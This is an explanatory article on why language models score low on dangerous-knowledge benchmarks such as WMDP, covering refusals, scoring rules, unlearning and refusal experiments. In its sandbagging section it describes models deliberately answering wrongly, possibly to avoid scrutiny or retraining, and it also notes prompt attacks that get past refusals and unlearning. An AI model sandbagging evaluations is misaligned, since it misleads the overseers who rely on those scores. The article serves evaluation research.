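# Why an AI model scores low on a dangerous-knowledge test: refusal, feigned ignorance, answer-format failure or real absence of knowledge

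## What a low score on a dangerous-knowledge test can mean

A dangerous-knowledge test is a set of questions about parts of biology, chemistry or computer security that would help someone planning an attack. The share that a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, answers correctly is its hazard score. Developers publish hazard scores with new models, and researchers use them to check whether a method for making models safer has worked. Both tend to treat a high score as a warning and a low one as reassurance. A low score may be falsely reassuring, because a model can lose marks for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

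### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on this problem uses one public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It has 3,668 questions, each with four options and one correct answer: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to produce.

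The name includes "proxy" because the test covers knowledge one step removed from the dangerous material. A public exam on how to build a weapon would itself help people build one, so the team wrote questions about what they call precursors, neighbours or components of that material. For example, a question may concern only one of a cyberweapon's several working parts. Experts flagged questions that came too close to the dangerous material, and the team removed them.

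The team kept 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish and tested one model on them before and after an attempt to remove its hazardous knowledge. Both times, the model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public test tracks the more dangerous knowledge it leaves out, but it doesn't show why a score is low, because both sets were scored the same way and anything that distorted one score would have distorted the other.

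Li and colleagues argue from this design that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. They add that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to put the facts together into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Ho and Berg (2025) reasoned the same way in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, after reviewing the biology tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. They concluded that low scores are a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that high scores are highly ambiguous.

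Capable models now rarely score low. GPT-4 got 82.2% of the biology questions right in the original WMDP paper, and by 2025 Ho and Berg considered the test largely saturated, with scores close to the ceiling. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 87% on biology and 64% to 77% on chemistry for four openly available models. If a model of similar general ability scores 30%, somebody has probably changed the model, or the test has gone wrong.

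### What a score without knowledge looks like

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes a reply by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. A tester can therefore score a four-option question by letting the model write a reply and looking for a letter in it, or by taking whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. Li and colleagues used the second method. The two methods can give quite different scores.

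Random guessing among four options gets 25% right on average, which is the chance level. On the biology part of WMDP, that is about 318 of 1,273 questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the same questions right. The score a model can reach from clues such as option length, with none of the tested knowledge, is the no-knowledge floor, and on WMDP's biology questions it is well above chance.

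### Four models that miss the same question

If baking were a dangerous subject, a test might include this question: Which ingredient makes bread dough rise, (A) salt, (B) yeast, (C) olive oil or (D) sesame seeds? Four models could all score zero on it for different reasons. The first replies that it cannot discuss baking. The second picks salt, although it would pick yeast if it weren't being tested. The third outputs a string of stray letters. The fourth never learned the fact and guesses wrong.

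A model can score low because it refuses to answer. Refusals mostly come from refusal training, in which developers train a model further on examples until it turns down requests that look harmful. This changes how the model responds to a question but may not change what it knows. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. When Li and colleagues put two of their questions to the model Yi-34B in open form, it refused to answer, but an automated attack on the wording of the prompt got answers in fewer than 50 steps. The safety of such a model depends on how hard its refusals are to get around.

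How much refusals lower a hazard score depends on the test. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions (about eight) and 1.7% of the chemistry questions (about seven), which is too few to matter, and the other three models refused none. But Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that models which answer WMDP questions in four-option form refuse a substantial share of them when the options are removed, so the same model could score very differently on a test with open questions.

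Deliberately choosing a wrong answer is sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines sandbagging as performing below one's capabilities on evaluations, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer on models that can recognise a test, says a model that shows high-risk abilities could face more scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use, which could give it a motive to sandbag. The definition does not require a motive, and much of the experimental work does not involve one. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers could train models to do badly unless a password appeared in the prompt. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on at least one task by 10 percentage points or more. Such a model's low score is misleading even if nothing in the model resembles a plan.

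Sandbagging is worse than refusal for anyone relying on the score. The model has the knowledge in both cases, but anyone who reads the replies can see a refusal, whereas a deliberately wrong answer looks exactly like an honest mistake.

The inference that Li and colleagues draw fits only one of the four models, the one whose training never included the fact. Genuine absence means that the knowledge is not stored in the model, so it does not come back when a tester rephrases the question, examines the model's internal workings or gives the model a little training on something unrelated. The most direct way to achieve this is data filtering, which removes documents on a topic before training begins. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text are the best example so far. Filtering is still a limited safeguard, because these models did well on hazardous biology questions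 when a passage containing the answer came with the question.

### Unlearning, unreadable text and general damage

Filtering requires training a model from scratch, which is expensive and does nothing for existing models. Unlearning instead tries to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model through further training. It deliberately lowers hazard scores, but it can also introduce the remaining causes of a low score.

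Two methods recur in this literature, RMU and ELM. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) was introduced with WMDP. It trains the model so that its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, move towards a large random pattern on hazardous text and stay close to their original values on ordinary text. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduced ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). ELM uses the model's own predictions of how an expert and a novice would write about a topic, and trains the model to make the expert's words less likely and the novice's more likely.

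RMU and ELM both bring the score down to near the chance level. RMU lowered the biology score of the small model Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Gandikota and colleagues, who measured slightly different starting scores for the same model, used ELM to lower its biology score from 64.4% to 29.7% and its cybersecurity score from 44.3% to 27.2%. Both biology results are well below the 46% that a test-taker would get by always picking the longest option. A model that knew no biology would not necessarily use that clue, but a score of 30% is not just the result of removing its biology knowledge and leaving the rest of its test-taking ability intact.

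A model trained to remove knowledge of a topic can also write gibberish when asked about it. Li and colleagues asked Yi-34B an open question on a hazardous topic after RMU and ran an adversarial attack on the prompt for more than seven hours of computing time. The model produced strings of repeated letters and words. Gandikota and colleagues used a separate model to measure how surprising Zephyr-7B's writing on the removed topics was, with higher scores meaning less natural text. The writing scored 6.0 before removal, 24.8 after RMU and 10.9 after ELM.

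A scorer that looks for a letter in text like this may find none. This is a format failure, and it doesn't show whether the model has lost the facts or still has them but garbles them in its output. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, since their method changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Format failures can also have ordinary causes. A model that correctly answers "yeast" gets no mark from a scorer that accepts only a single letter, even though it has shown that it knows the answer.

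A model can also score low because it has become worse at everything. When Li and colleagues applied an older unlearning method called SSD to Zephyr-7B, its score on hazardous biology questions fell by 13.5 points, from 63.7% to 50.2%. Its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell by 17.4 points, from 58.1% to 40.7%. Because the general score fell further, the lower biology score isn't evidence that SSD removed hazardous knowledge in particular. Another method, LLMU, lowered the biology score by only four points but left the model nearly useless in conversation, with its rating falling from 7.33 to 1.00.

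Unlearning can also damage a model's general knowledge, so unlearning papers normally report MMLU alongside WMDP. This check is sensible but coarse. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by a single point, but halved its score on the virology questions within MMLU, from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about what guessing would give. The damage also varies by model. Gandikota and colleagues found that RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's overall MMLU score from 62.1% to 40.1%. A badly damaged model is less useful to everyone, including attackers, but its low hazard score cannot show that unlearning singled out and removed the hazardous knowledge.

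### Where a wrong reading costs most

A low score can affect the decision to release a model. In a draft of its risk policy, xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models, suggested a threshold on WMDP's biology questions and gave 65% as an example. Its current policy, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), requires evaluations before public release, and these may include public benchmarks of dangerous capability. The framework also describes the company's most basic safeguard as training and instructing its public models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent.

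Training a model to refuse dangerous questions and relaxing other protections when it scores low are each reasonable policies, but they can interfere with each other. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the test questions, but refusal training makes it decline a quarter of all questions, equally often whether or not it knows the answer. If the tester runs the public version and counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 60%. That puts it below a 65% threshold even though it has forgotten nothing. A developer who then relaxes other protections because of that score has counted refusal training twice, once as a safeguard and again as evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

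Some developers draw narrower conclusions from the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results on WMDP's chemistry questions, scored by the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. It treats these results as a measure of knowledge under forced choice and explicitly leaves open whether the model would give hazardous help in an interactive setting.

Misreading a low score also does harm when the score is used to claim that unlearning worked. Li and colleagues present unlearning as a safeguard that should hold even when refusals fail, because an attacker who talks the model into cooperating would find no hazardous knowledge to extract. That is true only if the knowledge is absent, and the usual evidence for its absence is a drop in the hazard score. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) states, "Lower WMDP accuracy indicates stronger forgetting." *ICCU* (2026),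 whose method is called unlearning but works through refusal rules, treats WMDP as a test of whether a model can be kept from disclosing information. A lower WMDP score can therefore mean forgetting in one paper and declining to answer in another, and only forgetting would protect against an attacker who gets past the refusals.

There are already signs that many of these drops don't reflect a real loss of knowledge. Li and colleagues trained an RMU model further on cybersecurity text and its score recovered, though the new text could have taught it the material again. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model by storing its weights at 4-bit precision, and warns anyone who relies on unlearning for safety certification. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained, because rounding the weights doesn't teach the model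 new material.

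## How scoring rules turn refusals and unreadable answers into a score

A hazard score is an average of marks, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Refusals and gibberish are neither right nor wrong, so the tester needs a rule for marking them. Testers use several rules, and the choice can change the same model's score by more than 20 points.

### Comparing letter probabilities

Li and colleagues ran WMDP on the LM Evaluation Harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI that many papers use so that their results are comparable. They took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. The program's code gives a question 1 if that letter is correct and 0 otherwise.

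Suppose a model with strong refusal training gets the question about bread dough. It might give a probability of 90% to "I", the start of "I can't discuss baking", 4% to B, 2% to A and 1% each to C and D. If it were free to write, it would almost certainly refuse. The scorer ignores "I" and compares only the four letters. B (yeast) has the highest probability, so the scorer marks the answer right.

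Letter-probability scoring gets a letter for every question, even when the model would have refused or written gibberish, so it never records a refusal or a format failure. That makes it a better guide to what a model knows than to how it behaves. It is still imperfect, because whatever makes a model refuse or write gibberish may also change how it ranks the four letters, and the score can't distinguish the resulting errors from ignorance.

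### Reading what the model writes

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), instead has the model write out its answer to each WMDP question. According to Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the page for Inspect's ready-made version of the test, the prompt requires the entire reply to be the word "ANSWER", a colon and one letter. The software then reports simple accuracy.

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts a reply in the wrong format as incorrect. A scorer that detects a refusal or receives an empty reply can label it "no answer" instead, but by default that label is also worth 0 and the question stays in the denominator. Inspect leaves a question out when scoring itself fails, for example when a second model is grading the replies and its grade is unreadable. In UK AISI's example, a run with one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash during scoring and one unreadable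 grade has an accuracy of 50%, because only the first two questions count.

Scoring a refusal or an unreadable answer as zero is sensible on most exams. If a model won't answer a history question or can't follow a simple formatting instruction, the user gets nothing from it, so a zero seems fair. On a dangerous-knowledge test, a low score is treated as a good result, so the same zero makes the model look safer.

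Inspect records separate reason codes for refusals, empty replies and badly formatted replies, so anyone with the full logs can count them, but the headline percentage doesn't show these counts. An NVIDIA scorer for multiple-choice questions returns two results for each reply: whether it found an answer letter and whether that letter was correct. To publish both, a developer would need to report only one extra number.

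Some testers don't score refusals and unreadable replies as zero. They may drop those questions and average over the rest, or give each one the chance score of 0.25.

### Scoring each answer without showing the options

In a third scoring method, the cloze format, the tester gives the model the question without the answer options and measures how probable each of the four answers is as a continuation. O'Brien and colleagues did this for WMDP's biology questions. They ran the model four times per question, once for each answer, and took the most probable answer as the model's choice.

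The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token lowers that probability, so short answers would tend to score higher without a correction for length. Programs work with the logarithms of probabilities, which are negative numbers closer to zero for likelier text. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* describes the Harness's correction, which divides the logarithm by the answer's length in bytes (for plain English text, the number of characters).

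Suppose the question is which gas makes bread dough rise, and a model gives "carbon dioxide" a log-probability of −4.2 and "neon" −3.6. Without a correction for length, neon scores higher and counts as the model's answer. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length, 14 characters for "carbon dioxide" and 4 for "neon", gives −0.3 and −0.9, so carbon dioxide counts as the answer instead.

Some questions make no sense without their options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. O'Brien and colleagues removed 197 such questions, leaving 1,076. Scores are much lower in the cloze format: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model, got 72.4% on the full set of lettered questions and 46.3% on the cloze set. The change of questions may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the harder format, since the model can no longer compare the options with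 one another. Like letter-probability scoring, cloze scoring cannot detect a refusal, because the model never writes anything.

According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Prompt Formats*, a tester can switch between these methods by adding one word to a command. The same questions can run as lettered multiple choice, as cloze, as a written letter or as a step-by-step answer. Two papers can therefore use the same program and questions but report different quantities. Changing how the answer is selected can also reorder a leaderboard, according to earlier work cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), a study of multiple-choice testing.

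### Four ways to score 30%

A short formula shows how the causes of a low score combine when the model writes its answers and anything other than a right answer earns 0:

A = (1 − r − u) × [k(1 − d) + (1 − k)g]

A is the hazard score, and the other letters are shares between 0 and 1:

- r is the share of questions that the model refuses.
- u is the share that gets an unreadable reply.
- k is the share of questions to which the model knows the answer.
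- d is the share of those known questions that it answers wrongly on purpose.
- g is its success rate on questions to which it doesn't know the answer.

The part in square brackets is the score on questions with a readable answer, which comes from knowledge the model doesn't hide and some lucky guesses. The part in front reduces that score by the share of questions without a readable answer.

The formula assumes that refusals and unreadable replies are equally common on questions the model could answer and on questions it couldn't. Real models may well break this assumption. A model that refused mainly on questions it could answer would score lower than the formula predicts.

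Take a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, so that k is 0.6 and g is 0.25. When it cooperates fully, it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. If it scores 30% on a later test, any one of four changes could have caused the drop. The last three columns of the table show the score under different rules for refusals and unreadable replies.

| What changed | Size of the change | Counted as wrong | Left out | Credited at 25% |
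|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | r rises from 0 to 57% | 30% | 70% | 44% |
| Its replies are unreadable | u rises from 0 to 57% | 30% | 70% | 44% |
| It gives wrong answers on purpose | d rises from 0 to 67% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| It has lost the knowledge | k falls from 0.60 to 0.07 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A mixture of causes can produce the same score. If the model refuses 20% of the questions, gives unreadable answers to another 20% and deliberately misses a third of the remaining questions it knows, the score is again exactly 30%. Many other combinations also give 30%, so evaluators cannot identify the cause from the score alone.

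Counting refusals and unreadable replies would identify the first two rows of the table, but it wouldn't help a tester tell the last two apart. In both of those, the model gives a readable answer to every question and gets 300 right and 700 wrong out of every 1,000, whichever scoring rule the tester uses. Telling deliberate errors from lost knowledge takes other evidence, such as which wrong answers the model picks or what happens when someone trains it further.

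Unlearning research has the same problem outside multiple-choice tests. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to forget facts about invented people by making the original answers less probable. When asked what one person's parents did for a living, the model kept repeating the word "always". This reply scored 0.00 on three standard automatic measures of remaining knowledge, which is a perfect result for an unlearning method. The measures were based on how far the output was from the original answer, so gibberish scored well.

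### One unlearned model under four rules

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) published enough detail in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* to apply the same arithmetic to a real model. They gave WMDP's biology questions to a version of Zephyr-7B modified with RMU. They counted a reply as readable only if its first token was exactly A, B, C or D. Refusals, explanations and gibberish all counted as unreadable, so this test measures r and u only together.

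Only 36.9% of the replies to the 1,273 questions were readable, or about 470. Of those, 38.7% were correct, or about 182. The score depends on how the other roughly 803 replies are counted.

| Rule for the 803 unreadable replies | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 0.369 × 0.387 | 14.3% |
| Credit them at chance | 0.143 + 0.631 × 0.25 | 30.1% |
| Use letter probabilities for every question | measured directly | 30.2% |
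| Leave them out | 182 ÷ 470 | 38.7% |

These are all scores for one model on one set of questions. The 14.3% is below the 25% expected from blind guessing entirely because of the unreadable replies, since the model beat chance when it produced a letter. A reader who saw only the 14.3% might suspect the model of avoiding the right answers.

The second and third rules give almost exactly the same score because the model's letter probabilities were no better than guessing on the 803 questions with unreadable replies. The most probable of the four letters was correct on 25.2% of them. Crediting those questions at 25% was therefore about right for this model, but it would have produced far too low a score for a model that refused to write a letter but still gave the correct one the highest probability.

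The unreadable replies explain the difference between 30% and 14%, but not most of the drop from the 66.5% that Zephyr-7B scored before unlearning. If RMU had left the knowledge in place and only stopped the model from writing a letter, the score by letter probabilities should have stayed near 66%, but it fell to 30%. Either the knowledge is gone, or RMU has disrupted the model's ranking of the letters as well as its writing. The second possibility is serious because RMU works by scrambling activations, and letter probabilities can't rule it out.

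The formatting problem is specific to the topic. On a 100-question version of the general exam MMLU, 95% of the same model's replies were readable, so a tester who checked its formatting only on ordinary questions would have found few problems.

### What happens when refused questions are left out

In the table of hypothetical models, dropping refusals from the average recovered the correct 70%, but only because the formula assumes that refused questions are no easier or harder than the others.

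Suppose a test has 500 easy questions, of which a model can answer 90% correctly, and 500 hard ones, of which it can answer 50%. If it refused none, it would score 70%. If it refuses 400 of the hard questions and the score leaves out refusals, it gets 500 of the remaining 600 right, or 83%. If it refuses 400 of the easy ones instead, it gets 340 of 600 right, or 57%, even though it can answer just as many questions correctly and refuses equally often.

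The error from leaving questions out equals the share left out, multiplied by the difference between the model's accuracy on the questions it answered and the accuracy it would have had on the others. In the first case that is 0.4 × (83% − 50%), or about 13 points too high. This formula also fits Jang and colleagues' results, where the letter probabilities give an estimated accuracy of 25.2% on the unreadable questions. Leaving those questions out raises the score by 0.631 × (38.7% − 25.2%), or 8.5 points, which is the gap between 38.7% and 30.2%.

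Usually nobody knows what a model would have scored on the questions it refused, and even the direction of the error isn't obvious. Models are trained to refuse questions that look dangerous. Those could be the hardest questions on the test because they are the most specialised. Or they could be easier than average because they mention notorious diseases and weapons that appear in thousands of ordinary articles.

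A tester who assumes nothing about the missing answers can only give a range. The lower end counts every missing answer as wrong, and the upper end counts every one as right. For the RMU model, this range would run from 14% to 77%, which is too wide to be useful. The range is narrow when refusals are rare. gpt-oss-120b refused about eight biology questions, so its range is less than one point wide.

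### How high a model can score without the knowledge

The examples so far set g, the success rate without knowledge, at 25%. That is too low for WMDP's biology questions, because always picking the longest option gets 46% of them right.

O'Brien and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by showing three models only the four options, without the question, and asking them to choose. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 180 questions, so the models were probably relying on many of the same clues.

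The models might also have memorised the test, which is public. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024. Llama 3.3 did best of the three models, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result as a whole.

A model that scores about 50% without seeing the questions may still be using some biology, because it can rule out options that would be false whatever the question was. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* cites research suggesting that models do choose answers by eliminating clearly wrong options. The longest-option rule uses no biology, so 46% is the safer estimate of the no-knowledge floor. The higher figures show how well a knowledgeable model can score from the options alone.

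If g is 0.46 instead of 0.25, the formula gives a score of 46% even when k is zero. A model that used the clue and answered every question honestly and readably could not fall to 30% just by forgetting biology. Because g depends on both the model and the test, a tester has to measure it for each pairing.

Evaluators nonetheless often treat 25% accuracy as the mark of successful removal. Li, Wang and colleagues, whose model repeated "always", interpret WMDP scores closer to 25% as stronger unlearning. The company LatticeFlow AI uses the same idea in a product, and its *Harmful Knowledge* describes a safety score for four-option questions that is highest at exactly 25% accuracy and falls as accuracy moves away from it. On WMDP's biology questions, this scale would rate a model that knew nothing and chose the longest option as fairly unsafe, but would give the top score to a model so damaged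 that it picked letters at random.

To deal with the shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 items that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. Their figures imply that, still without the questions, the three models get between 27% and 34% of the remaining items right, close to chance. These rates are low partly because the removed items were ones these models got right, and another model might still find usable clues in the rest.

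Models that see the questions also score lower on the smaller set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 72.4% of all questions correctly, but it got 89.1% of the 405 guessable questions right and only 64.6% of the other 868. Gemma-3 4B, a smaller model, scored 61.0% overall and 52.4% on the 868. A score on the 868 questions is therefore a better measure of knowledge than a score on all 1,273, and a low score is easier to compare with 25%. But removing the guessable questions corrects only g, so a model that refuses or deliberately picks wrong answers can still score low on the rest.

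## Experiments on refusal: the same questions with and without answer options

A tester who suspects that refusals are lowering a hazard score can ask the same questions with and without lettered options and compare how often the model refuses. Epifantsev and colleagues did this in November 2026 with all 3,668 WMDP questions and two small, openly available chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. When the models had to pick a letter, they refused almost none of the questions, even those they usually refused without options.

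### WMDP with the options removed

For the open version, the team deleted the four options and reworded any question that depended on them, so that "Which of the following genes" became "What genes". About 13% of the cybersecurity questions, 31% of the biology questions and 43% of the chemistry questions needed rewording. The team posed each open question to Llama 10 times and to Qwen 8 times, with some randomness in word choice, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". It then sorted the questions into those Llama never refused, refused in one to five runs, and refused in six or more.

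In the multiple-choice version, a question counted as refused if the model's most probable next token was not A, B, C or D. Unlike ordinary letter-probability scoring, this test could have detected refusals, but it found almost none, even among the questions that Llama refused in most of its open runs.

The open version did produce refusals, in 3,713 of Llama's 36,680 replies (10%) and 375 of Qwen's 29,344 (1%).

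Both models picked the right letter about as often on questions they refused in open form as on questions they never refused. In some subjects, accuracy was slightly higher on the mostly refused questions. So refusal training doesn't seem to have made these models worse at ranking the answer letters, which is one way it could have lowered a score based on letter probabilities. Leaving refused questions out of an average can also skew it if they are easier or harder than the rest. Asking them again with answer options gives an idea of the difference in difficulty, which was small for these two models.

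This evidence has two weaknesses. Epifantsev and colleagues found no statistically significant link between refusal and correctness, but Qwen refused so rarely that they could have missed a modest one. Some correct choices will also have come from clues in the options rather than from knowledge. They conclude that the models answer multiple-choice questions with knowledge they decline to state when the options are removed, which is probably true of many questions but not all.

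### How a letter displaces a refusal

The team also looked inside the models for the reason. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36. The tuned lens translates the activations at a middle layer into a prediction of the next token. Researchers can apply it at every layer to see roughly where the prediction settles.

To follow a refusal this way, the team needed a single token to represent it. For Llama they chose "I", which began 99.5% of the model's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies. For Qwen they used "I" and "As" (as in "As a language model").

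With options, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The jump looked the same whether or not the model refused the question in open form, and the refusal token's probability stayed near zero throughout. Without options, the refusal token's probability rose gradually, from about layer 11 to layer 25 in Llama and from layer 16 to layer 35 in Qwen. This comparison calls for caution because the team trained a separate lens for each format. In multiple-choice prompts the outcome is mostly a letter, so a lens trained only on them may be less sensitive to the early stages of a refusal.

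A second measurement, which doesn't depend on the lens, compares a prompt's activations with the model's refusal direction. Earlier research found that refusal in chat models depends largely on this one direction in the activations. Researchers can estimate it by taking the average activations on prompts the model refuses and subtracting the average on prompts it answers. The table gives the cosine similarity between the activations and this direction at layer 11 of Llama, where the direction was clearest. A value of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

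| Prompt | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |
| Mostly refused WMDP questions, asked with options | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, asked in open form | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Clearly harmful prompts | about 0.34 |

On this measure, adding the options and the multiple-choice instructions brought hazardous questions close to harmless ones. Even in open form, the WMDP questions were far from the clearly harmful prompts, which fits the benchmark's aim of staying one step away from the most dangerous material. The team treats the Qwen result as only suggestive because all the values were close to zero and only 67 refused questions were available.

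In the third experiment, the team disabled some of Llama's attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. They ranked the heads by how strongly each one raised the model's scores for the four answer letters, then disabled the top 10 on questions that Llama mostly refused without answer options but answered correctly with them. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling 10 randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little.

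Epifantsev and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that choosing a letter suppresses refusal. The effect is real but small, as the correct letter was still about 13 times as probable as the refusal token. It also has a simpler explanation. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so disabling heads that favour the letters leaves more for other tokens, including "I". Most of these heads are in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter has emerged. The experiment therefore shows that letters and refusals compete for the next token, but it is weaker evidence that the letter stops a refusal from forming earlier. In Qwen, the same intervention didn't bring refusals back.

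The order of the layers also suggests that something in the prompt itself lowered Llama's similarity to the refusal direction. The similarity was already low at layer 11, several layers before the correct letter appeared, and a later layer can't affect an earlier one while the model reads a prompt.

### The instruction to reply with one letter

Unlike an open question, a multiple-choice prompt usually lists the options and tells the model to reply with only a letter. The team tested these two features separately on 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly when given options.

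Listing the options was not enough to prevent refusals. With the options listed but no instruction to give only a letter, the probability of the refusal token was about 0.5. A sentence explaining that the question was multiple choice and had one correct answer left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding the one-letter instruction cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. The result held for three wordings, and it made no difference whether the instruction came in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Qwen behaved the same way.

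Two multiple-choice tests can therefore produce different numbers of refusals. A model should rarely refuse when the test accepts only a letter, but it may refuse much more often when it can explain its reasoning first. Epifantsev and colleagues did not test the second format, and they switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before replying.

Both models have about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the intervention worked only on Llama. But the basic finding may extend to larger models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the much larger gpt-oss-120b, which does reason before it answers, also refused very few WMDP questions.

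### What this means for a hazard score

Refusals barely lower the score when a test forces the model to answer with a letter. If an openly available model scores 30% on such a test, a tester can usually set refusal aside and consider other explanations, such as deliberate errors, damage from unlearning or real ignorance. A high score is weak evidence of whether the model would refuse the same questions from an ordinary user, because Llama gave correct letters for questions that it mostly declined to answer without answer options.

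On open-ended tests, the effect of refusals depends heavily on the questions. Llama's 10% refusal rate on open WMDP questions would lower a score of 60% by about 6 points. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% of harmful chemistry requests. At that rate, a model able to answer every question correctly could score at most 7.3% if refusals counted as wrong.

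The gap is also wide for gpt-oss-120b, which refused 47.1% of the requests in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) but only 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions. *BioTIER* put 398 expert-written, high-risk biology requests to each of 52 models 10 times. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The *BioTIER* requests are more dangerous than the WMDP questions, so the answer format can't explain the whole difference. But the 0.6% is still a very poor measure of how cautious the model is.

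Refusals can lower scores even more on agentic tests, in which a model works through a task in many steps using software tools. One refusal can end the whole task. A model with a 5% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps will reach the end only 36% of the time, however skilled it is.

In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on nine tasks involving protein-design software. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every task. Claude Sonnet 4, released months before Opus 4.5, attempted them and was one of the two best performers. The team excluded refusals from its scores and omitted the seven models from its results table. Scoring refusals as zero would have made Claude Opus 4.5 look less capable than Claude Sonnet 4. Partial refusals are harder to spot. *ABC-Bench* (2026), another set of agentic biology tasks, reports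 that some models refused every run of a task while others refused only some runs.

A model can also score low on an agentic test without refusing or lacking the skill. In the study by Cai and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped early without using any tools or following up on its plan. Its average score on one protein-design task was 0.29, but 0.97 without the runs that stopped early.

### Score changes that don't come from refusal

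Subtracting a model's open-ended score from its multiple-choice score does not isolate the effect of refusals, because the two formats differ in other ways. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 matched questions in both formats. The table shows the average scores on four of the tests. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

| What the test measures | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
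|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The first three tests measure how safely a model behaves, and none of them tests hazardous knowledge. Their scores rose by about 5 to 20 points when the answer options were removed. The grading method also changed, because a program read the letters in multiple-choice replies while another language model graded the open answers. The score changes therefore combine the effects of the format and the grader.

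MMLU is the closest of the four to a hazard test because it measures knowledge. All five models scored lower on it without answer options. Part of the reason may be that recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Some questions also made little sense without their options, and leaving out three of these reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered in a single call. A hazard score could fall by a similar amount without options even if the model never refused, so a tester has to count refusals directly.

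Refusal counts also depend on how refusals are detected. Gringras found that using keywords instead of a language model judge would have changed four of five exploratory findings, and reversed some of them. Epifantsev and colleagues relied on keywords. However, in *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared a phrase-matching program with a panel of language models on a sample of 150 biology prompts, and the two methods agreed 97.3% of the time. In all four disagreements, the program missed a hedged refusal. If the same holds for WMDP, the refusal counts for Llama and Qwen are probably accurate for blunt refusals and slightly too low overall.

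### Refusals by provider filters

Llama and Qwen ran without any outside safety system, so every refusal in that experiment came from the model itself. Commercial providers often add a filter, a separate program that screens requests before they reach the model or replies before they reach the user. A block by the filter may look just like a refusal by the model to a user or a simple scorer.

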